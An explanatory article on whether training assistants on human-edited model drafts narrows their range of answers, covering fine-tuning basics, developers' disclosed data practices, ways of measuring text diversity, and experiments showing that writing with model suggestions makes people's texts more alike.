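# Loss of diversity when training data is written by editing model drafts

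## What does it mean to write training data by editing a model's draft?

A company makes an AI assistant such as ChatGPT by taking a language model, a program that predicts text, and training it further on examples of good answers. People can write these examples from scratch, but some companies instead ask them to correct a model's drafts.

When many people edit the same model draft, their answers may vary less than if each person had written from scratch. If the model is then trained on the edited drafts, its own range of answers might shrink, and it might be trained on its own habits of phrasing as though people had chosen them.

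### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, they feed a model an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google dialogue model of the same name that was pretrained on 1.56 trillion words of web documents and public dialogue. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that nobody needs to label such text, because the right answer is whatever token comes next.

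A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of that gap. The developer collects demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a response worth imitating, and trains the model to raise the probability of those responses. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

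Here p is the probability the model gives a token based on all the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. So the model learns little from words it was likely to produce anyway and a lot from unlikely ones. Most words in an edited draft may be likely ones.

In OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators, the people paid to produce or label the data, first write demonstrations for SFT. They then compare several model outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI uses these comparisons, called preference data, to train a reward model that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

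At every stage, one can think of the model as a response distribution, which gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. A user sees one sample from this distribution. Training moves probability from some responses to others, and "narrower" below means that a few kinds of response have taken up most of the probability.

### Four ways to produce one demonstration

Suppose a model is asked a hundred times, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What should I do?" It recommends a polite note seventy times and a chat at the door twenty times. The other ten answers vary.

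An annotator who writes from scratch has only the prompt, so what the model would have answered doesn't influence her. Suppose the prompt asks what to do about a neighbour's barking dog. She once had this problem and found that the owner worked nights and didn't know about the barking, so she suggests offering to walk the dog in the evening. The next annotator would write something else, perhaps about keeping a log for the council.

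When the model suggests text as she types, she writes "Your neighbour may not" and the screen shows "be aware of the problem, so start with a friendly note." She can accept the suggestion with a keystroke or keep typing. Her sentences alternate with the model's, and her idea about the evening walk stays in the text if she doesn't let the suggestions replace it.

In the third arrangement, she starts with a complete draft. Seven times in ten, it recommends the note and includes a template and a cheerful closing line. She deletes the closing line, corrects a false claim about noise laws and tidies the template, but she keeps the recommendation. She could discard the draft and write about walking the dog instead, but then it would have saved her no work.

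An editor may instead see several drafts, pick the best and edit that one. If each draft independently has a 70% chance of recommending the note, there is a 51% chance that at least one of two drafts recommends something else (1 − 0.7²). With ten drafts, the chance is 97%. She therefore sees more of the model's range than an editor with one draft. Whether the data keeps that range depends on which drafts she and her colleagues pick, and if they all like the note, they will keep picking it.

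Developers can also stop at the picking. Curation means choosing which model outputs enter the training data without changing a word of them.

### What developers have disclosed

The InstructGPT demonstrations are a clear example of responses written by people. For ChatGPT, a sibling model, OpenAI (2022) reported that trainers instead wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of conversations, with model-written suggestions to help them compose the responses. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data. It did not disclose whether the suggestions were phrases or complete replies, or how much of the suggested text trainers kept, so this case could count as either use of a typing aid or draft editing.

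Around the same time, OpenAI also practised curation. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises OpenAI's "Model index for researchers", which described text-davinci-002 as fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* contains the same description. Neither source gives the proportions of the two kinds of data.

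For Google's *LaMDA*, crowdworkers talked with the model, or read through old conversations turn by turn, and checked each of the model's statements for claims about the world. They marked a statement "good" if it needed no checking. Otherwise they researched the claim with a search tool and a calculator, and could rewrite the statement to include their findings and a source. Google collected 40,000 annotated turns this way. In one of the paper's examples, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the search tool returns 35, and the corrected version changes that number.

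*LaMDA* used the edits to train the model to correct a draft, given the conversation, the draft and the search result. Training a model to give the edited text as its first answer is a different task, and the two could affect variety differently.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also trained a reviser in *HelpSteer3*, an NVIDIA project, and published the data and protocol. More than a dozen models produced the drafts at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most likely next token. One pool of annotators wrote feedback, and a separate pool edited the drafts to follow it. The team left out drafts that most annotators found perfectly helpful, because nobody could improve them, and unhelpful drafts, because they would have needed complete rewriting. That left 14,461 drafts with edits. A model trained on these edits often returned the draft unchanged. Wang and colleagues suspect the loss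 function, because human edits keep most of a draft's opening tokens, so the model can get most tokens right by copying.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) provides the clearest example of choosing a response and then editing it. Annotators saw two responses to each prompt, each from a different model, and rated which was better and by how much. They could then improve the preferred response, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its own text. This gave Meta three ranked responses for some prompts, with the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta used these rankings to train its reward model. It did not report what share of the data was edited.

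For SFT, Meta relied mostly on automated curation. It typically sampled 10 to 30 responses to each prompt from its latest model, and the reward model picked the best. It also added synthetic data aimed at particular skills, along with small amounts of human-curated data. Meta writes that "most of our training data is model-generated", and human annotations made up only 2.4% of the multilingual part. This doesn't fit the standard definition of SFT. A recent survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), still describes SFT as training on manually annotated pairs.

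*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes human rewriting, in this case for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. To give the model a readable starting style, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had annotators rewrite an earlier model's reasoning in a more natural, conversational form. DeepSeek then put the rewritten examples into prompts so that a language model could rewrite more data in the annotators' style, and people checked the results. An outside analysis, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), notes that the exact composition of this starting data remains unknown.

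In several later reports, models do work that an editor or writer might have done:

- The reasoning model in *Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (2025) learned from millions of instruction–response pairs, and the "annotator" was another model, gpt-oss-120b.
- In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) DeepSeek used carefully designed prompts to get its first examples of reasoning combined with tool use.
- *Motif 3* (2026) draws mainly on existing datasets from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, plus synthetic data. Its developers also collected corrected actions for tasks that an early version had failed; the description of the data leaves open whether people or models made the corrections.

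The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes many reasoning models as starting from instruction data that developers have filtered and polished from the output of existing models. This does not show that human editing has stopped, because technical reports tend to give more detail about datasets than about the people who worked on them. But the best-documented examples of people editing drafts are one to four years old, and software may increasingly do the editing.

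### Why hand people a draft at all

The obvious reason to edit a model's draft is speed. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) used a program to label pieces of model reasoning and then corrected the labels by hand, with the stated aim of reducing the workload. Those were labels, not responses, but the same motive readily applies to editing drafted responses.

Cost can also push people out of the process altogether. *Xuanwu* (2026), which describes a content-moderation model, started from about 8 million raw samples. It judged full manual annotation "prohibitively expensive", so it used other models for cross-checking and filtering. Meta similarly argued that intensive human annotation could in theory fix its model's coding faults, but that synthetic data was cheaper, came in larger quantities and didn't depend on annotators' expertise.

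Developers also want consistency, so some loss of stylistic variety is intended. DeepSeek worried that reasoning that switched between languages would confuse users, and it wanted a first-person voice throughout. In later rounds, Meta added standing instructions to steer sampled responses towards a desired tone, style and format.

Editing can raise quality, as *LaMDA*'s sourced corrections were meant to do, but it doesn't always. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* compared a model's summaries with human-revised versions. The revisions had less irrelevant material and fewer factual errors, but raters judged them worse on overall quality and on missing information, possibly because they were shorter.

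### The four links in the worry

The concern about lost diversity involves four claims: editing model drafts makes people's writing more alike, training on that writing makes the model's output less varied, repeating the process reduces variety further, and users end up worse off. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true. Few experiments directly test all four together, so most of the evidence bears on one claim at a time.

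The claim that drafts make people's text more alike is the closest to ordinary experience, and experiments on co-writing with a model have tested a similar claim. It could still be false for training data if editors rewrite heavily, or if the drafts come from enough different models to be varied already. The result also depends on the comparison, since annotators who write from scratch for one employer follow one set of guidelines and their text may already be fairly uniform.

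Training on such text doesn't necessarily narrow the model. Suppose a developer samples responses from a model at temperature 1, which follows the model's own probabilities, and trains the model on all of them unedited. On average the first training step changes nothing, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples. Narrowing has to come from something else: drafts sampled at low temperature, selection that favours one kind of answer, too few samples to cover rare answers, or editors who all push the same way. Editors who push in different directions would widen the distribution. A narrow assistant also doesn't prove that edited drafts made it narrow, since choosing the response a reward model scores highest out of 30 could do that without an editor.

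A model's habits can compound only if its output is used to train later models, and developers do train this way. Meta went through six rounds of training for Llama 3 and sampled new synthetic data from its latest models in each. The worry is model collapse, in which rare outputs disappear over repeated rounds and variety shrinks. New prompts and human judgements in each round can weaken this effect. Developers also sometimes remove a habit, though only if they notice it. Meta found too many emojis and exclamation points in its early data and filtered them, and it limited the share of examples containing stock apologies.

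The harm to users depends heavily on what they ask. Nadal's age has one correct answer, so a model that stops giving others has improved. But someone who asks about a barking dog and has already left a polite note needs one of the rarer answers. That person sees only one response at a time, so they can't tell what else the model might once have suggested.

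## How is diversity in text measured?

Whether editing model drafts makes training data less diverse depends on which texts one compares and what counts as a difference. Two answers can express the same idea with hardly any words in common, or share most of their words but express different ideas. Researchers use many measures of diversity, which often rank the same texts differently.

### Variety across writers, answers and datasets

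Comparing ten annotators' answers to the question about the barking dog shows how much the writers differ from each other. Asking one model the same question ten times shows how varied its response distribution is. Diversity can also be measured across a whole training set, by pooling the responses to its thousands of different prompts and looking for repetition.

These three quantities can change independently. Ten thousand answers to ten thousand different questions will look varied because the questions differ, even if each is the answer the model was most likely to give. A dataset with only one response per prompt also doesn't show how differently a second annotator would have answered.

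Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, measured diversity in three ways. They hired 38 people to write short argumentative essays, either alone or with suggestions from one of two language models, and collected 10 essays on each of 10 topics in each condition. They compared essays on the same topic, compared the five suggestions a model offered at each request, and counted repeated phrases across the 100 essays in each condition.

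### Counting repeated words and phrases

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For a pooled set of texts:

share of unique n-grams = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

A score of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice. The score depends heavily on n. In the essays that people wrote alone, Padmakumar and He found a score of 0.119 for single words and 0.991 for five-word runs, since everyone uses "the" but few people write the same five words in a row. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) adds up the scores for n = 1 to 4, so its version can reach 4.

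Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a translation's n-grams, usually up to length four, also occur in reference translations. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, replaced the references with the model's other outputs. For N texts s₁ to s_N, *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) gives the formula as:

self-BLEU = (1/N) × [BLEU(s₁, all the others) + … + BLEU(s_N, all the others)]

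A high Self-BLEU score means the texts repeat one another, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Shaib and colleagues compare texts in pairs instead of comparing each text with all the others. Using more reference texts also gives each phrase more chances to match, and *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that it is unclear how many sentences Zhu and colleagues used. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

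File compression offers a faster method. A program such as gzip saves space by storing a repeated string once and pointing back to it, so repetitive text shrinks more:

compression ratio = original size ÷ compressed size

A higher compression ratio means less diversity. Shaib and colleagues describe the inverse ratio in their prose, but their formula and scores use this one. They also replace each word with a grammatical label, such as "noun", and compress the result. This catches sentences that have the same structure but different vocabulary.

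Self-BLEU and other pairwise scores are slow to compute on large training datasets, because 50,000 texts form about 1.25 billion pairs. Shaib and colleagues estimated that these scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for instruction datasets of roughly that size.

### Comparing texts in pairs

Padmakumar and He's homogenization score is an average similarity. For an essay d on a topic with M essays:

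hom(d) = [sum of sim(d, d′) over every other essay d′ on the topic] ÷ (M − 1)

They average this over all the essays in a group. The function sim can be any measure of similarity between two texts. One of their choices was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual balanced form, this is:

ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the shared sequence ÷ (length of text 1 + length of text 2)

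*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) turns any similarity score into a diversity score by averaging it over pairs of texts and negating the average. A distance can be averaged the same way, without the negation. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) measures the distance between two texts by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer text.

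To compare meaning, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

diversity = 1 − average of cos(u, v) over all pairs

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure on stories that answer the same prompt. BERTScore, the other similarity measure in Padmakumar and He's study, also uses embeddings, but of the individual words in each text.

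The same formula can measure style if the embedding model has learned to place texts by one author close together, whatever their subject. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind, LUAR, to study how people edit drafts, because LUAR was the best at matching unassisted texts to their writers.

### Counting ideas

Padmakumar and He also tried to count what the essays argued. They had a language model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then grouped similar points into clusters:

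share of unique key points = number of clusters ÷ number of key points

The grouping used 1 minus ROUGE-L as the distance between two points. A threshold set how far apart points could be and still count as the same.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid the need for clusters by borrowing from ecology, where researchers ask how many equally common species would be as diverse as a given population. For n texts, they fill an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair, divide it by n, and compute the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result:

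Vendi Score = exp(−[λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λₙ log λₙ])

Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise the structure of such a table. If the texts fall into groups with similarity 1 inside a group and 0 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are each group's share of the texts.

If the ten rare answers among the earlier hundred about the barking dog all differ, there are 12 recommendations, with shares of 0.7 for the note, 0.2 for the chat at the door and 0.01 for each of the others. The Vendi Score is 2.8, so the answers are about as varied as three completely different ones. If the model instead recommends the note 78 times and the chat 22 times, with no rare answers, the score drops to 1.7.

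The average similarity of two answers rises from 0.53 to 0.65 in the same case. Friedman and Dieng object that such averages become less sensitive as diversity grows. The Vendi Score doubles when the number of equally common recommendations goes from two to four, and again when it goes from 20 to 40. The average similarity falls from about 0.5 to 0.25 with the first change, but only from 0.05 to 0.025 with the second.

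*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, q, that controls how much rare items count:

Vendi Score of order q = (λ₁^q + … + λₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

As q approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary score. At q = 0.5, losing the ten rare answers lowers the score from 5.2 to 1.8. At infinite q, the score depends only on the most common answer and barely falls, from 1.4 to 1.3. The paper recommends a q between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite q for finding duplicates. A low q is useful for detecting model collapse because rare outputs disappear first.

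### Two sets of four answers

The measures can give opposite results even on a few short sentences. Each answer below has six words. Four of them express one idea:

- Leave your neighbour a polite note.
- Write them something friendly about it.
- Post a kind letter next door.
- Try explaining the problem on paper.

The other four offer different ideas in one template:

- You could try leaving a note.
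- You could try calling the council.
- You could try wearing some earplugs.
- You could try walking the dog.

| Measure | One idea, four wordings | Four ideas, one template | More diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unique words | 23/24 = 0.96 | 14/24 = 0.58 | One idea |
| Average ROUGE-L similarity | 0.03 | 0.53 | One idea |
| Share of unique ideas, as a reader would count them | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/4 = 1 | Four ideas |

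Every pair of template answers shares three of six words, "you could try", so ROUGE-L is at least 0.5. The answers about the council and the dog also share "the", which raises the average to 0.53. Among the paraphrases, the only repeated word is "a".

Self-BLEU doesn't distinguish between the two sets. No four-word sequence occurs twice in either set, so the standard score, without the adjustments some programs make for short texts, is 0 for both.

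Automatic clustering can do worse. With ROUGE-L and a threshold of 0.6, one of four thresholds that Padmakumar and He tried, the template answers merge into a single "idea" and the four paraphrases stay separate, when the template answers should stay separate and the paraphrases should merge. These sentences are an extreme case, and key points that one model has summarised in one style probably share more words when they share an idea. Padmakumar and He found the same pattern when they clustered with BERTScore.

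### How a score can mislead

The most common problem in measuring diversity is text length. A longer text has more chances to repeat itself, so most measures make it look less diverse. Shaib and colleagues compared news articles by journalists, averaging about 450 words, with GPT-4's summaries of them, averaging about 55. The compression ratio was 2.62 for the articles and 2.36 for the summaries, so the articles appeared more repetitive. When the team cut every text to the length of the shortest summary, the articles scored 2.27 and the summaries scored 2.29.

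Length also affected a comparison of Dolly and Open Assistant, two datasets for training assistants. Dolly at first looked more varied, with a compression ratio of 2.58 against 2.89 (a lower ratio means more varied text). With length controlled, Open Assistant looked more varied, at 2.37 against Dolly's 2.83.

*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* shows the same fault in the share of unique n-grams. In several collections of dialogue, *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found that the share fell in a roughly straight line as responses got longer. The paper proposes dividing the number of different words by the number one would expect at that length. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as:

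adjusted score = N ÷ (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here N is the number of different words, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. The expected number of different words assumes that every word in the vocabulary is equally likely, which is not true of any real language. The adjusted score stayed steady as the dialogue responses got longer, but it may not remove the effect of length from other kinds of text.

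The number of texts also affects measured diversity. Suppose a model gives the 12 recommendations from the Vendi Score example, each with a probability equal to its share in that example. The number of different recommendations, divided by the number of answers, will average about 28% in a sample of ten answers and about 8% in a sample of a hundred, although the model hasn't changed.

Nonsense can raise a text's measured diversity. Tevet and Berant had a model finish a story about a fire next door. At temperature 0.25, four of its five endings were "It was a fire." At temperature 1.1, one ending was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." The broken sentence adds new words, and a word count doesn't measure whether they make sense.

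Paraphrase can still affect diversity scores based on embeddings. In Li and colleagues' experiment, chains of AI agents planned, wrote and revised stories. Two chains produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Yet measured diversity among the AI stories rose slightly, by 0.024, over two rounds of revision. A language model classed 44% of the agents' changes as paraphrase. Li and colleagues warn that paraphrasing can raise an embedding-based score without changing the plot, though they don't show that it caused this rise.

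The choice of clustering threshold can change a diversity score more than differences between the texts do. For one set of essays written without a model, Padmakumar and He found that the share of unique key points was 0.98 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.54 at 0.8. Neither number means much on its own, but their comparison between groups is more convincing because the order of the groups stayed the same at all four thresholds.

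Style scores may also fail to measure what writers care about. Baumler and colleagues asked 81 people how well their edited drafts captured their personal style, and the answers had a correlation of only 0.244 with LUAR's similarity scores. The writers may have overlooked traces of the model's style, or LUAR may respond to features that don't matter to them. The scores also compared texts written for different tasks, such as wedding vows and apology letters, which could hide part of a person's style.

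### Do the measures agree with people?

Tevet and Berant ran the clearest test of diversity measures. They asked crowdworkers to write a set of five responses to a prompt, with content as different as possible. The same workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning, to make a second set. A good measure of content diversity should separate the two kinds of set. The researchers repeated this for three writing tasks, with 200 sets each, and found the cut-off on each measure that best separated them.

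Guessing would sort half of the sets correctly. The share of unique n-grams sorted 67% to 77% of them correctly, depending on the task, compared with 79% to 90% for the embedding model Sentence-BERT and 81% to 95% for the average rating from ten people. The sets were meant to differ widely in diversity, so every method should do worse on the subtler differences between edited and unedited answers.

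A second test varied a model's temperature. N-gram scores followed temperature more closely than human ratings did, and Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes wording. This weakens any study that validates a diversity measure by showing that it rises with temperature.

Human judgement of diversity is also flawed. In pilot work, raters gave low diversity scores to varied sets of poor responses, so Tevet and Berant had raters first judge the quality of one response, then told them to ignore quality when scoring diversity. Raters also struggled to judge more than ten responses at a time.

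Shaib and colleagues tested whether the measures agree with one another and can distinguish human text from model text. Compression ratios closely tracked most other word-based scores, while self-BLEU added separate information. Average BERTScore similarity hardly differed between human and model summaries. They also rescored Padmakumar and He's essays, which were about equally long in all three groups, and five measures ranked the groups in the same order. This makes the ranking less likely to be an artifact of one formula, but agreement between measures can't show that they capture what a reader would call variety, and the team collected no human ratings of diversity.

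Newer work hasn't settled how to measure diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) tests measures on pairs of sentence sets with similar quality, which is sensible because quality biases raters. But the diversity ratings come from GPT-4o, so a high score shows that a measure agrees with another model. The test also leaves out the hard cases, where GPT-4o rated the two sets within half a point of each other.

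*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) proposes measuring diversity by how hard each text is for a language model to predict given the others. On Tevet and Berant's human-labelled sets, the measure's sorting accuracy was 3.7% to 21% lower than Sentence-BERT's. The paper reports the temperature test only for completeness, because its authors doubt that temperature is a good label for meaningful diversity.

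### What a sound comparison needs

To test whether edited drafts vary less than responses written from scratch, a company should have several people answer each prompt by each method, following the same guidelines. The responses written from scratch are the human baseline needed to judge whether a score of, say, 0.6 is high or low. If a question has one right answer, even the baseline responses would vary little in content.

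Both sets should contain the same number of responses per prompt, of similar length. If the lengths differ, the company could truncate the longer responses, but this hides repetition near the end, such as a model's stock closing line. The company could instead score blocks of a fixed number of words and average the results, which keeps the endings. Shaib and colleagues also warn that different random samples from one dataset can differ in diversity, so drawing several is worthwhile.

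Pairs of responses are not independent evidence. Ten responses make 45 pairs but come from at most ten writers, so counting each pair separately would make the result look more certain than it is. Padmakumar and He's significance test on homogenization scores has a milder version of this problem, because the scores of any two essays on the same topic both include the comparison between them.

Diversity scores also need a separate measure of quality, as Friedman and Dieng recommend for theirs. Li and colleagues had 227 people rate the creativity of the stories in their study. Briesch and colleagues trained models on logic expressions so that a program could check whether each output was correct. With edited drafts, a quality measure would help distinguish a loss of useful suggestions from a loss of factual errors.

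No single diversity measure is enough. Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting compression ratios for words and for grammatical labels, self-BLEU, and a count of longer phrases that recur across texts, along with average length. These mostly detect repeated wording and sentence structure. To measure the diversity of ideas, the company should also use sentence embeddings and have people read small sets of responses to the same prompt. An editor who rewords every sentence of a draft but keeps its recommendation can raise the word-based diversity scores, while users still get the same advice.

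## Do people write more alike when a model makes suggestions?

In most experiments, people who write with the same language model produce texts more alike than those of people who write alone. The increase in similarity is usually modest, and a few results show none. The participants wrote essays, stories and lists of ideas, not demonstrations for training an assistant, so the experiments are indirect evidence about training data written by editing model drafts.

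### Three hundred essays

The experiment by Padmakumar and He comes closest to annotation work. They hired 38 writers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $20 an hour. All were native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting. In each session, a writer produced three essays of about 300 words on different topics, in random order: one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. The topics came from a *New York Times* series for students, such as "Should College Athletes Be Paid?" The sessions produced 300 essays, 100 in each condition.

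GPT-3 was a base model here, meaning it had only gone through pretraining. The InstructGPT model, text-davinci-003, had also learned from human feedback. Developers who give people drafts to edit generally get them from assistants trained on feedback, so the InstructGPT essays are more relevant.

When writers pressed the tab key, five possible continuations appeared, each up to 30 tokens long. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. On average they made about nine requests and accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time. The software logged every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could tell whether each character came from the writer or the model.

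| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters written by the model | none | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity of key points (ROUGE-L) | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Similarity of full essays (ROUGE-L) | 0.1498 | 0.1523 | 0.1621 |
| Unique key points, threshold 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.971 | 0.950 |
| Unique key points, threshold 0.6 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.877 |
| Unique key points, threshold 0.7 | 0.792 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
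| Unique key points, threshold 0.8 | 0.543 | 0.514 | 0.494 |
| Unique five-word runs | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.977 |

Writing with InstructGPT raised the average similarity of key points by 8% compared with writing alone, a statistically significant difference. Writing with GPT-3 raised it by 3%, which was not statistically significant.

The average essay had about seven key points, so each condition had nearly 700. At a threshold of 0.6, the essays people wrote alone contained about 645 distinct points, and those written with InstructGPT contained about 600. The share of unique key points was significantly lower with InstructGPT than in either of the other conditions at every threshold.

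Phrases also recurred more often in the essays written with InstructGPT. "Keep up with the news" occurred 14 times in those essays and 6 times in the essays people wrote alone. Many of the phrases that recurred most with InstructGPT echoed the wording of the essay question, while people writing alone more often repeated stock phrases such as "but on the other hand".

The effect varied by topic, and the InstructGPT essays had the highest median similarity on seven of the ten topics. Padmakumar and He also rated ten essays from each condition for relevance, grammar and depth, and found no clear differences. Ten essays are too few to rule out a small change in quality, but there was no sign that the loss of variety came with better essays.

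### Whose text was more alike?

The essays could have become more alike because InstructGPT supplied similar text to everyone, or because its suggestions changed what people wrote themselves. The keystroke logs made it possible to test both explanations.

InstructGPT's suggestions were less varied than GPT-3's. The five continuations it offered for each request had an average ROUGE-L similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3. Padmakumar and He also sorted the five-word sequences in the essays by whether a person or a model wrote them. People's own phrases repeated about equally often in all three conditions, but InstructGPT's phrases repeated much more often.

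They sorted the key points the same way. For each one, they found the most similar sentence in the essay and credited the point to the model if the model had written more than half of that sentence. By this count, the models contributed around 40% of the key points in a typical essay. People's own points were equally alike whichever model they used, but InstructGPT's points were more alike than GPT-3's.

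So the loss of diversity came from the model's text, and the writers' own text stayed as varied as before. The evidence for this is stronger for phrases than for ideas. Padmakumar and He couldn't fairly compare the writers' own key points with those of people writing alone, because only some of the points in a co-written essay come from its human author, and a partial list varies more from essay to essay. They also warn that their study covers single interactions, and that people might change with repeated use.

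Padmakumar and He describe this result as relatively optimistic. It is less reassuring for edited drafts, because nearly all the text comes from the model and the editor adds little writing that could make it more varied.

The question about the barking dog gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose people who write alone choose evenly among ten recommendations, so that two of them agree 10% of the time. Two of the model's answers agree 53% of the time, because 70% of them recommend the polite note. A person and the model agree about 10% of the time. If each annotator keeps the model's recommendation with probability a, and otherwise gives her own:

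chance that two annotators agree = 0.53a² + 0.10 × 2a(1 − a) + 0.10(1 − a)²

Two annotators agree 15% of the time if they take a third of their recommendations from the model, and 45% of the time if they take 90% from it. Their own ideas stay just as varied in both cases, but at 90% few of those ideas reach the data.

The 45% isn't a forecast, because an editor can replace a recommendation by changing one sentence and leaving the rest. But in the essay experiment, essays with more InstructGPT text also tended to be slightly more like the others on their topic, and essays InstructGPT wrote by itself were more alike than those GPT-3 wrote by itself.

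Li and colleagues note that most research on homogenization studies people who remain responsible for the whole piece while a model makes suggestions. Someone editing a model's draft instead starts with an argument and structure that came from the model.

### When the suggestion comes first

People's own writing can change if they see a model's idea before they start. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Of these, 95 worked without AI, 100 could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. In the one-idea group, 82 people asked for an idea, and in the five-idea group, 93 asked for at least one.

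A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. They scored stories from writers with access to one AI idea 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and stories from writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher. Scores for usefulness, which covered how well a story suited its readers and whether it could become a published book, were 3.7% and 9.0% higher. The least creative writers, as measured by a word-association test, gained the most.

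The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of people writing alone spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases are 11% and 9% of that range. The averages include people who never asked for an idea, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

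Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than stories by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser conclude that the ideas partly anchored the writers. Repetitive text from the model is unlikely to be the only cause, because GPT-4 supplied only three-sentence ideas and people wrote the stories.

Timing may explain the difference from the essay experiment. An essay writer could settle on an argument before pressing the tab key for suggestions of at most 30 tokens each, whereas a story writer could see a suggested plot before thinking of one. An editor with a complete draft is more like the story writer, because she reads the model's advice to leave a polite note before she has had a chance to remember the neighbour who worked nights.

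Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found a similar pattern in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, where 36 people came up with ideas using either ChatGPT or Oblique Strategies, a deck of creative prompt cards. Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT, though each person's own ideas varied about as much with either tool.

A company that checks annotators one at a time could miss this effect, because each person's work could look as varied as ever. The overlap would show only when someone compared several people's answers to the same prompt. The experiment compared two aids, though, so part of the gap could come from the cards making people's answers less alike than they would have been with no aid.

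### Vocabulary, culture and opinions

Even very short suggestions can affect writing. Padmakumar and He cite *Predictive text encourages predictable writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), an experiment in which people with predictive keyboards wrote shorter image captions with fewer rare words. These keyboards suggest likely next words, so people who accept the suggestions can end up using fewer rare words without changing what they want to express.

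The direction of the change also matters, because some writers' styles are already closer to the model's than others'. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied Indian and American writers in *AI suggestions homogenize writing toward Western styles and diminish cultural nuances*. If American writers already write much like the model, its suggestions change their writing little, while Indian writers lose more of what makes theirs distinctive. An average over all writers would hide this difference. A company that hires annotators in several countries, partly to get a range of styles, could lose some of that range by giving them all drafts from the same model.

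*Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggestions can change what people think. According to the summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026), 1,506 participants wrote with an assistant that leaned towards one side of a debate, such as whether social media is good for society. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and what they later reported believing.

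The researchers made the assistant one-sided on purpose, so the experiment shows that an assistant can influence writers, but not how biased an ordinary assistant is. Bias also makes writers more alike only if they are all exposed to the same bias. If half the participants had an assistant that praised social media and the other half had one that condemned it, the two groups would become less alike. Annotators who edit drafts from one model are all exposed to the same bias.

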